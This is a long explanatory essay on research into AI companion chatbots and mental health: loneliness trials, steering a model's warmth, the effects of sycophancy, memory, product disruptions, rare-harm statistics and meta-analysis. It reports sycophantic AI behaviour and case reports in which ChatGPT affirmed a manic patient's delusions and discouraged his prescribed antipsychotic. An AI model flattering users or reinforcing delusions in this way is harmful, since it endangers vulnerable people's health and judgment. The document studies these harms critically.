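If "vulnerable" means lonely, the chatbot reduces vulnerable people's loneliness by an average of 2 points, since (100 × 3 + 50 × 0) / 150 = 2. If it means isolated, the chatbot increases their loneliness by 2 points on average. If it means lonely or isolated, the average effect is zero. All three statements would be correct, so a newspaper could accurately report any of them.

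Researchers should therefore choose their definition of vulnerability, including the questionnaire and cut-off score, before they see the results. Otherwise they may try several and report the most striking result, perhaps without realising how misleading this is. Testing four definitions against two outcomes gives eight chances of a false positive, and the probability of at least one is about 34% if the tests are independent and use a 5% significance threshold. Researchers should also classify participants before they start using the chatbot, because it could change how lonely they are and therefore who counts as lonely.

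The best definition of "vulnerable users" depends on the decision it will inform. A regulator considering an age limit needs results for teenagers, including those with plenty of friends, while a charity that visits isolated pensioners needs results for people who live alone and rarely see anyone. Both can make little use of evidence that AI companions harm "vulnerable users" until they know which people the researchers studied.

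## How the design of the chatbot changes its effects

Like "vulnerable user", "AI companion" is a loose term. Participants in the trials described so far talked to Replika, a student persona called Luda, a supportive bot called Sam, or an AI tool of their choice. Some design choices seem to matter much more than others. Whether the chatbot used voice or text seemed to make little difference in Fang's trial. But in one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same GPT-4 model relieved loneliness far more when instructed to be caring than when instructed to be formal. A trial of one product may therefore be poor evidence about another.

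People using the same chatbot can receive different treatments, depending on what they discuss with it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week ChatGPT trial with the same three kinds of conversation as Fang's. Emotional support occurred in 43.1% of conversations when researchers assigned personal topics, but in only 9.6% when participants could talk about anything. If the effect of emotional support is proportional to its share of conversations, this gap of about 34 percentage points would produce only about a third of the full effect. Finding no difference between such groups is therefore weak evidence that emotional conversations have no effect.

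### Turning one trait up and down

Replika and ChatGPT differ in so many ways that comparing them would not show which feature matters. Kirk and colleagues instead used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, and varied only its relationship-seeking, which is how strongly it invites a bond, for instance by claiming to have feelings.

They controlled it with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The researchers wrote no new instructions for the model. They used about 16,000 examples, each contrasting a relationship-seeking reply with one that kept its distance, to find a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added at one layer, and less likely when subtracted:

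steered numbers = ordinary numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how warm the model is. The trial set it to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is at its warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can undo them by asking a chatbot to act more like a tool or more like a friend. In simulated tests of such requests, relationship-seeking shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale in models with written instructions, but by less than a quarter of a point in the steered model.

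Participants in the four-week trial talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the dose, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They made the same random assignments in their separate single-session study.

### A dose-response curve with a peak

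Users found the chatbot most appealing at λ = 0.5 and less appealing at full strength (λ = 1). Attachment also peaked at a moderate setting. Only five settings were tested, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Two sound studies can contradict each other when they test different parts of a curve with a peak. Suppose users rate a chatbot 60 out of 100 for engagement at λ = 0, 66 at 0.5 and 61 at 1. Researchers who compare the first two versions will conclude that relationship-seeking raises engagement by six points, while those who compare the last two will conclude that it lowers engagement by five.

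The appeal of warmth also depends on when researchers measure it. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19, which accounts for the change over the 19 sessions after the first:

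11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4

The gap narrowed partly because people tired of the friendly chatbot, but about half of the narrowing came from their growing fonder of the unfriendly one. A company that chose a chatbot's personality based on users' reactions to their first conversations would overestimate how much users will enjoy warmth a month later.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Relationship-seeking versions raised this distress by 6 points out of 100. It also rose in all groups over the month, by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined.

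### One in 23, or one in 11

Kirk and colleagues describe this combination as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. To see how many individuals showed it, they estimated each person's trend over the month and counted people whose separation distress rose while their enjoyment fell. They then calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

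number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The result was 23 both for relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI and for emotional compared with political conversations, which means about 4.3 extra people in every 100 for each treatment. For both treatments together, compared with neither, it was 11. Adding the two separate increases gives 8.7 in every 100, or one in 11.5, so the combined result is roughly what we would expect if each treatment added its own risk and neither made the other worse.

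"Harm" overstates what the researchers counted, because they classified people only by the direction of the two trends. Someone who became slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly less amused by the chatbot counted the same as someone who could hardly stop using it. In an earlier version of the paper, the three numbers were 20, 28 and 12, and 23.4% of all participants fitted the pattern. Most of those who fitted it probably weren't in trouble. The finding is best read as an early warning that warm chatbots discussing personal matters can become harder to give up without becoming more enjoyable.

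### No lasting benefit from warmth

A month with relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and connection with others). The intervals in the earlier version ran from −0.10 to 0.06 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.04 to 0.13 for social health, so a large average effect is unlikely. But the study compared warm AI with cold AI, so, like Fang's trial, it can't show how either compares with no AI.

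The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed their emotions finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, equivalent to moving from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. Topics were randomly assigned, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the emotional conversations were harmful or the political ones were beneficial.

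Kirk and colleagues compared people who had a month of political or emotional conversations with people in the single-session study. Participants all came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned to the two studies. A month of political conversations was associated with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better than a single session. In the earlier version, a month of emotional conversations made no difference by this comparison, and the researchers suggested that these conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

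The interval reported for the 0.09 estimate cannot be right. An interval of this kind should be centred on the estimate, but this one runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which puts its centre at 0.165. The earlier version gave the same interval for an estimate of 0.16, so the researchers probably updated the estimate and forgot to update the interval. If the new estimate is as precise as the old one, its interval runs from just above zero to about 0.18, which is little evidence that arguing about policy with an AI improves emotional health.

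At the end of the study, participants could either say goodbye to their AI or leave immediately for the same pay. After a month, 44% stayed to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. Repeated use may well have created the extra attachment, but participants weren't randomly assigned, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be more inclined to say goodbye to a chatbot.

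### When the chatbot agrees with everything

The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right) as well as its warmth. The model's score on standard sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to "relationship-seeking" may therefore be due to sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with users while keeping its instructions about tone the same. In the longest of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something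 unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because agreement could do the most damage in these cases.

People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a standardised effect of 0.20), but they did not spend less time with others. Both groups talked to an AI equally often, so the comparison could detect only the effect of the chatbot agreeing with users. The result for time spent with others is therefore compatible with the French trial and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which AI use reduced human contact.

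It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers asked about satisfaction in weekly surveys, and the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys of the study. The neutral chatbot was unusual too, because a second AI model removed anything validating from its replies. Most commercial assistants probably fall somewhere between the two, in which case they would differ from the sycophantic one by less than 0.20. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. Of the four main outcomes, the sycophantic chatbot clearly changed only one, people's inclination to take personal problems to the AI instead of to friends and family.

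Ibrahim and colleagues think that a listener who understands without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic chatbot. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap explained 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers also tested another possible explanation, that an agreeable chatbot lowered people's opinion of whoever they had complained about. They found no increase in blame among 1,099 people, but only tested this after one conversation.

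De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief of loneliness in their experiments to feeling heard. Their explanation and this one could both be right. Feeling completely understood by a chatbot at night may ease loneliness until morning and also make a friend's distracted reply the next day more disappointing. Neither team randomly assigned how understood people felt, so the idea that this feeling causes both effects remains a good hypothesis.

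When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. Among the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), those who felt dependent on AI differed from the others on only one of fifteen design features, validation. With fifteen comparisons, one difference could easily be chance, and whatever made people dependent may also make them seek validation. The difference does fit the experimental results, though.

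### Does it help if the chatbot remembers?

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or to their emotional and social health. Memory did make them see the AI as slightly more of a friend and slightly less of a tool.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), examined personalisation more closely. Its 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationship problems with a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's life and personality, and a third group's had no personal information. Participants rated the first two versions as more personalised than the third, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations,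 but closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups.

The differences that did appear were mostly small and depended on the kind of personalisation. People whose chatbot had a memory disclosed slightly more personal information, an average of 3.34 items, against 3.04 without personalisation. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but disclosure rose significantly faster with memory. When asked, they did not report disclosing more. They were also more willing to accept plausible suggestions from the AI, but that analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for the many outcomes they tested.

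Both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the profile. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, but as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it had already received instructions on how to personalise its replies, and these may have caused the difference. The effect of "memory" in a trial can therefore include changes in the chatbot's manner that are unrelated to remembering.

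After the five days, participants without personalisation and those with the memory version felt less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, while those with the profile version did not. This decline resembles the shift towards AI advice that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but it might have happened without a chatbot, since every participant used one.

The two personalisation trials had fairly similar results, even though one lasted four weeks and the other five days. Memory seems to add little to a chatbot's appeal within a few weeks, although Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations and could have missed smaller ones. The results still weaken De Freitas's objection to the trial by Li and colleagues, which was that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Even if Sam didn't, remembering them would probably have made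 little difference in two weeks. Forgetting may matter much more to someone who has confided in the same companion for three years.

### Products that change during and after a study

Companies change chatbots much faster than researchers publish. Do and colleagues collected 30 disruptions dating from February 2023 to May 2026 and sorted them into six types. Each type has different consequences for anyone reading an older study.

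| What the company changed | Events | Example | Does an older result still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate shut down | Only to similar products |
| Limited the amount of chat or its history | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of chat | Perhaps not to heavy users |
| Narrowed what users could discuss | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic chat for teenagers | Perhaps not to the users affected |
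| Replaced or updated the underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2 | Only if the behaviour that mattered is the same |
| Closed one way of reaching the product | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's app store | Probably |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play | Only if the feature did not cause the result |

A change of model is the easiest design change to overlook, because the product keeps its name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, excessively flattering, and reversed it within days. Researchers running a ChatGPT trial that month could have unintentionally given participants a more sycophantic chatbot for part of the study. In a year-long survey, people who report using the same companion at the start and end may have talked to several models.

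Researchers can keep the chatbot from changing during a study by fixing the version, but that version then becomes outdated. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. OpenAI had already removed users' access to GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Fixing the version made the experiment on sycophancy better controlled, but also made it a poorer guide to what ChatGPT users were experiencing by then.

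Users also change the chatbot themselves. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that people in relationships with AI used strategies to steer their companions more after a damaging model update, and after joining communities where users share these strategies. Two people using the same app on the same day can therefore have quite different companions. Trials that give everyone a new chatbot miss these differences, and so underrepresent the people who have put the most work into theirs.

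### The effect of losing a companion

Sudden changes to a chatbot can also affect users directly, and trials with a stable chatbot cannot measure that risk. Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the disruptions. At the start of an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would do so afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.

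Loneliness did not clearly rise in the average event. When a company removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a kind of intimate conversation, the odds of lonely posts rose by 35% more than in other events. When the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the old model for a while, the odds rose by 49% more than when it did.

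These comparisons rest on only 19 events, which differed in many other ways. The measure is also doubtful here, because software that looks for the vocabulary of lonely or suicidal people may flag users who write that their companion has "died". But minor changes were counted only if users had complained, which should make those changes look worse, so this selection probably did not create the contrast with major losses.

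In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI became less lonely, but they had volunteered for a temporary break. Replika users whose partner's personality changes overnight haven't agreed to the change and don't know whether the old personality will return. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

### What an older result says about a current product

An older result is most useful when it concerns a feature that researchers can measure in new products. Kirk and colleagues did this for relationship-seeking by scoring replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, between the ordinary Llama model and the setting that users found most appealing. Relationship-seeking had been rising by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. In a separate test, raising λ by 1 increased the score by 2.39 points,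 which gives a rough yearly change in dose:

0.95 / 2.39 ≈ 0.4

If the trend had continued, the typical model would have passed λ = 0.5 within about seven months, and further increases in warmth would have begun to put users off. Companies may just as well have changed direction, particularly after the complaints about flattery. The calculation is approximate because different AI models graded the two sets of replies, and companion apps add their own instructions to the models they use. But anyone can repeat the scoring on a chatbot released this month, whereas a finding about "Replika" or "ChatGPT" that gives no version or date can't be compared with other results.

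## Rare and severe harms that trials are too small to detect

A chatbot could leave average loneliness almost unchanged and still contribute to a few suicides. Suppose 1,000 people use one, and 999 feel no different but one becomes lonelier by three standard deviations, a very large change. The average rises by 3 / 1,000 = 0.003 standard deviations. Fréget and colleagues designed the French trial, with its 12,365 participants, to detect average effects of 0.06 standard deviations, which is twenty times larger. Finding no average effect in a trial is therefore consistent with a psychiatrist's report of a patient with delusions, and with the claims of families who have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides.

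### What a trial without a single case can rule out

Researchers can also count severe cases directly, but a count of zero is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a chatbot causes a crisis in a share *p* of its users. Each user has a chance of 1 − *p* of avoiding one, so the chance that all *n* users in a trial avoid one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

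(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If none of 1,000 chatbot users in a trial has a crisis, the risk could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, which would mean up to 300,000 cases among 100 million users.

Only people who used the chatbot count towards *n*. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, about 90 people used it, so recording no harm among them would still be compatible with a risk of 3.3%.

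The bound also covers only the length of the trial. A thousand people who use a chatbot for four weeks accumulate about 77 years of use. If the risk stays constant over time, finding no cases among them is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3 / 77, or 3.9%. Assigned sessions of ten minutes a day are also unlikely to reproduce the kind of use that precedes a crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as less obvious harms that may come first.

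Trials often exclude people with suicidal thoughts or a history of psychosis. This protects them, but it removes the people a chatbot is most likely to harm. If only the excluded people are at risk, there will be no cases of harm in the trial, however large it is.

In practice some participants would have a crisis with or without a chatbot, so researchers have to detect a difference between two small rates. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly this many people:

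*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect a chatbot doubling the risk of a severe harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The trials of AI emotional support described here are all far smaller.

### How seldom trials record harm

Most trials are too small to detect rare harms, and many do not look for harm at all. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 randomised trials of chatbots that measured depression or anxiety, and found modest average benefits. In 23 of the 39, the researchers reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events, which are harmful events that happen during a trial, whatever their cause. Harm may still have occurred in those 23 trials, because someone who becomes seriously ill may stop answering questionnaires and be recorded only as a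 dropout.

The median trial in the review had 124 participants, and 31 of the 39 trials lasted two months or less. None specifically recruited people with psychosis or bipolar disorder. Several "clinical" samples consisted of people with physical illnesses such as diabetes or irritable bowel syndrome.

One of the better-documented trials tested Therabot, a chatbot for people with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. According to Sohn and colleagues, staff in this trial of 210 people stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is good practice, but it means the trial tested a chatbot with clinical supervision, which people who use chatbots on their own usually don't have.

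Trials of mental health apps, a broader category, have a similar gap. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% of people deteriorated (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

A headline could turn this into "mental health apps make one user in fifteen worse", but people with depression or anxiety often get worse without an app. The review found no significant difference in deterioration between app users and comparison groups. The odds ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01. Odds are the number of people who deteriorate divided by the number who don't, so if 6.7% of app users deteriorate, an odds ratio of 0.79 implies about 8.3% in the comparison groups:

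(0.067 / 0.933) / 0.79 ≈ 0.091, and 0.091 / 1.091 ≈ 0.083

If anything, the apps look slightly protective, but this doesn't prove that they harmed nobody. An app that prevented deterioration in four people out of 100 and caused it in two others would also look protective.

### What companies know about users in crisis

Companies have far more users than any trial. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many people show signs of a crisis in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives these totals:

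| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These October 2025 figures appear to be the latest of their kind. OpenAI published figures on teenagers a year later, but they measure time spent using ChatGPT rather than distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours straight.

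The percentages are uncertain because OpenAI is looking for something very rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The three groups also overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 could also overcount, because the same people may appear in several weeks. The yearly total for suicidal intent could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people show it every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each time.

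The share of conversations about mental health in an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, described by the medical information service epocrates, depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined that category. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem.

Even if the figures were exact, they would show how many users are in crisis, not how many are in crisis because of ChatGPT. If 1.2 million users show suicidal intent in a week and 1.1 million of them would have felt the same without ChatGPT, it has caused 100,000 crises. If 1.3 million users would have felt suicidal without ChatGPT, it has prevented 100,000 crises. OpenAI's percentage is the same in both cases. A crisis helpline would report a far higher share of suicidal callers, but that would not mean the helpline made them suicidal.

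Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, since nobody could have it without ChatGPT, but this doesn't show whether the attachment leaves people worse off. The "one in 23" figure calculated by Kirk and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it includes people who had changed only slightly.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real AI conversations, gets closer to counting harm by looking for distortion of the user's grasp of reality. About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential for such distortion, and 0.048% showed evidence that some had occurred. At 100 million conversations a day, the second rate would mean about 48,000 conversations with such evidence each day. The number of people affected is unknown, because one person who is gradually losing touch with reality can have dozens of these conversations. The conversations also can't show what that person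 would have come to believe without the chatbot.

### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

Case reports follow individuals closely enough to show what the chatbot wrote and when. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, slept about five hours over the next six nights, and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice.

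The transcript is strong evidence that a widely used chatbot affirmed the delusions of a man with mania and contradicted his doctors, but weak evidence that the chatbot made him ill. Shah and Morrin call any contribution from it speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause. He recovered after the hospital restricted his use of ChatGPT, but he also had medication, sleep and therapy.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a different order of events in a 13-year-old girl. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months before she developed mania. The chatbot had told her that a boy she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it. Lost sleep could plausibly lead to mania, whatever the chatbot wrote. But she also had a family history of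 mood disorder, probably had a viral infection, and regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a third case, in which a 19-year-old already had a diagnosis of psychosis when his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started the illness, though it might have prolonged it. The heavy use might equally have been a symptom.

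Reports of "AI psychosis" therefore include one case in which chatbot use followed drug use, one in which it preceded mania, and one in which a patient turned to a chatbot while already ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The suspected mechanism is easy to reproduce, at least in simulations. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 77 model variants talk to simulated users in crisis. GPT-4o and other models of its generation reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models tested in 2026. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages are not rates among real users, but they suggest that reports about GPT-4o may overstate the danger of current models.

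A chatbot might also do harm without writing anything dangerous. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot's availability may have deprived her of a chance of help, but only if she would otherwise have told one of them, and her chat history can't show whether she would have.

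Lawsuits can add evidence that doctors and journalists rarely get, because a court can order a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal documents. But a complaint is one side's account, many cases settle before a court decides what happened, and people who were helped have no reason to sue. A civil claimant also usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused a particular death, whereas epidemiologists estimate its effect across a population. Suppose heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by half. Of every 150 suicides among heavy users, 100 would have happened anyway and the chatbot would have caused 50, so it would probably not be the cause of a death picked at random from the 150.

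### How researchers could estimate a rate

A case-control study starts from the people who fell ill, so it needs far fewer participants than a trial. Researchers might ask 200 people with a first episode of psychosis, and 200 similar people without one, how much they used chatbots in the preceding months. If 60 of the patients and 40 of the others were heavy users, the odds ratio is:

(60 / 140) / (40 / 160) ≈ 1.7

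For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. If 3 in 10,000 people who are not heavy users fall ill each year, about 5 in 10,000 heavy users do, which is two extra cases. The 95% interval, about 1.1 to 2.7, is wide but excludes 1 even with only 400 participants.

The weak point is measuring past use. After a crisis, families search the patient's phone, as the 13-year-old's parents did, but nobody searches the phones of healthy people. Early psychosis can also lead someone to chat all night before anyone notices they are ill. Researchers would therefore need dated chat records from well before the first symptoms.

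Health records do not rely on memory, but so far they contain little about chatbots. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

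Dividing 38 by 54,000 (0.07%) does not give the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one. Staff recorded chatbot use only when it came up. Some of the 38 might also have deteriorated without using a chatbot. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to find out whether each person used a chatbot, including people who never became patients, and then track their diagnoses.

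AI companies hold the missing information about use, and Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames much of the gap in knowledge on their deliberate opacity. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot that allowed some outside research. Three outside groups designed their own studies of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and were free to publish inconvenient results, but none studied severe mental health harm. Claude sorted roughly 250,000 conversations into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. This protects users' privacy, but Anthropic acknowledges that it makes classification errors hard to catch.

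A bigger obstacle to studying rare harms is that the logs end when a person stops using the chatbot. That person may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, gone into hospital or died. Linking accounts to health records would show which, and with hundreds of millions of users, sample size would no longer be a problem. A company could release a safety update to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early and compare the two groups' later hospital admissions. Linking the records would probably require users' consent, though, and a person who is convinced that someone is stealing their thoughts is unlikely to give it.

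## What pooled trials of mental health chatbots and apps show

Pooling trials gives a more precise estimate of a chatbot's average benefit than one small trial can, but it cannot recover harms that nobody recorded. Mental health chatbots have been studied for longer than AI companions, going back to a 2017 trial of Woebot. Across the trials that Sohn and colleagues pooled, people given a chatbot finished with depression symptoms 0.31 standard deviations lower than those in the comparison groups, and anxiety symptoms 0.28 lower. Both averages are statistically significant, but they are a poor guide to how the next chatbot will perform because the trials' results differ far more than chance can explain.

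### How researchers combine trials

A meta-analysis is a weighted average of trial results. In the simplest kind, researchers assume that every trial estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. That is implausible here. One trial in the pool tested a chatbot that coached people with Parkinson's disease in smiling and speaking, and another tested a stress coach for university students. In a random-effects meta-analysis, researchers assume instead that each trial has its own true effect, and they estimate the average of these effects:

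trial result = average effect + this trial's true departure from it + chance error

The standard deviation of the true departures is called τ (tau). It has the same units as the effect, so if the average is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, about two thirds of the true effects lie between 0.2 and 0.4. It also changes how much each trial counts:

weight = 1 / (chance variance + τ²)

In a trial with two equal groups, the variance due to chance is roughly 4 divided by the number of participants. If τ were zero, the largest depression trial in the pool, with 1,489 students, would count about 30 times as much as a trial with 50 people. With τ at 0.4, it counts only about one and a half times as much. This is reasonable, because a huge trial of one chatbot provides little information about the others. But it also allows one small, faulty trial to shift the average a long way.

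Most reviews describe the variation between trials with I², the share of it that comes from real differences rather than chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical chance variance)

People often read a high I² as a sign that effects vary a lot, but it also depends on the size of the trials. Suppose τ is 0.1. In trials of 100 people, the chance variance is 0.04 and I² is 20%. In trials of 4,000 people, the chance variance is 0.001 and I² is 91%, although the true effects vary by exactly the same amount. For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, reported τ² as well. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed Character.AI users.)

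The most useful figure for someone choosing a chatbot is the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as trials accumulate. A prediction interval also includes the spread of true effects:

prediction interval ≈ average ± 2 × √(τ² + standard error²)

Even with a thousand trials, it would still extend about two τ on either side of the average.

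### A modest average and a wide range

For depression, Sohn and colleagues pooled 38 trials and reported a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.46 and an I² of 85%. Their article gives no prediction interval, but these figures are enough for a rough one. The confidence interval is 0.29 wide, or about four standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.072. If the trials were equally precise, the variance of their results would be 38 times the square of that, and 85% of it would be real variation:

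τ² ≈ 0.85 × 38 × 0.072² ≈ 0.17, so τ ≈ 0.41

The prediction interval is then 0.31 ± 0.84, or about −0.5 to 1.15, which ranges from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. If true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one new trial in five would have a true effect below zero. Chatbot users in those trials would do worse on average than the comparison group, which doesn't mean that the chatbot would harm a fifth of its users. The calculation uses rounded figures, and the lower end is too pessimistic if a few trials with enormous effects created much of the spread. For anxiety, the same method gives a τ of about 0.64 and a wider interval, from about −1.0 to 1.6.

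An effect of 0.31 is modest. Most of the trials measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. If scores have a standard deviation of five or six points, as they did at the start of the Woebot trial, the average benefit is between one and a half and two points.

Some of the variation depends on who took part. The average effect on depression was 0.64 in clinical samples (95% interval 0.20 to 1.09), 0.34 in people with milder symptoms (0.13 to 0.55), and 0.07 in nonclinical samples (−0.01 to 0.15). An effect of 0.64 moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 74th percentile, and an effect of 0.07 to about the 53rd. The three sets of trials also differed in other ways, so symptom severity may not fully explain the differences. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could have exaggerated the improvement in clinical samples,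 but the randomised comparison groups should largely account for that. People with few symptoms have little room to improve, which is a more convincing explanation.

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, chiefly because participants rated their own symptoms and probably knew whether they had been given a chatbot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) were more lenient in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, rating none of the 11 trials they reviewed at high risk. Ten of those trials are also in Sohn's review, which rated only four trials below high risk, so the two teams must have disagreed about at least six.

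Both teams used the same rating tool but differed over whether people who know they have been using a chatbot can report their own depression without bias. The stricter answer seems more sensible, given the risk of demand effects, but a high-risk rating does not show that there was any bias, or how large it was.

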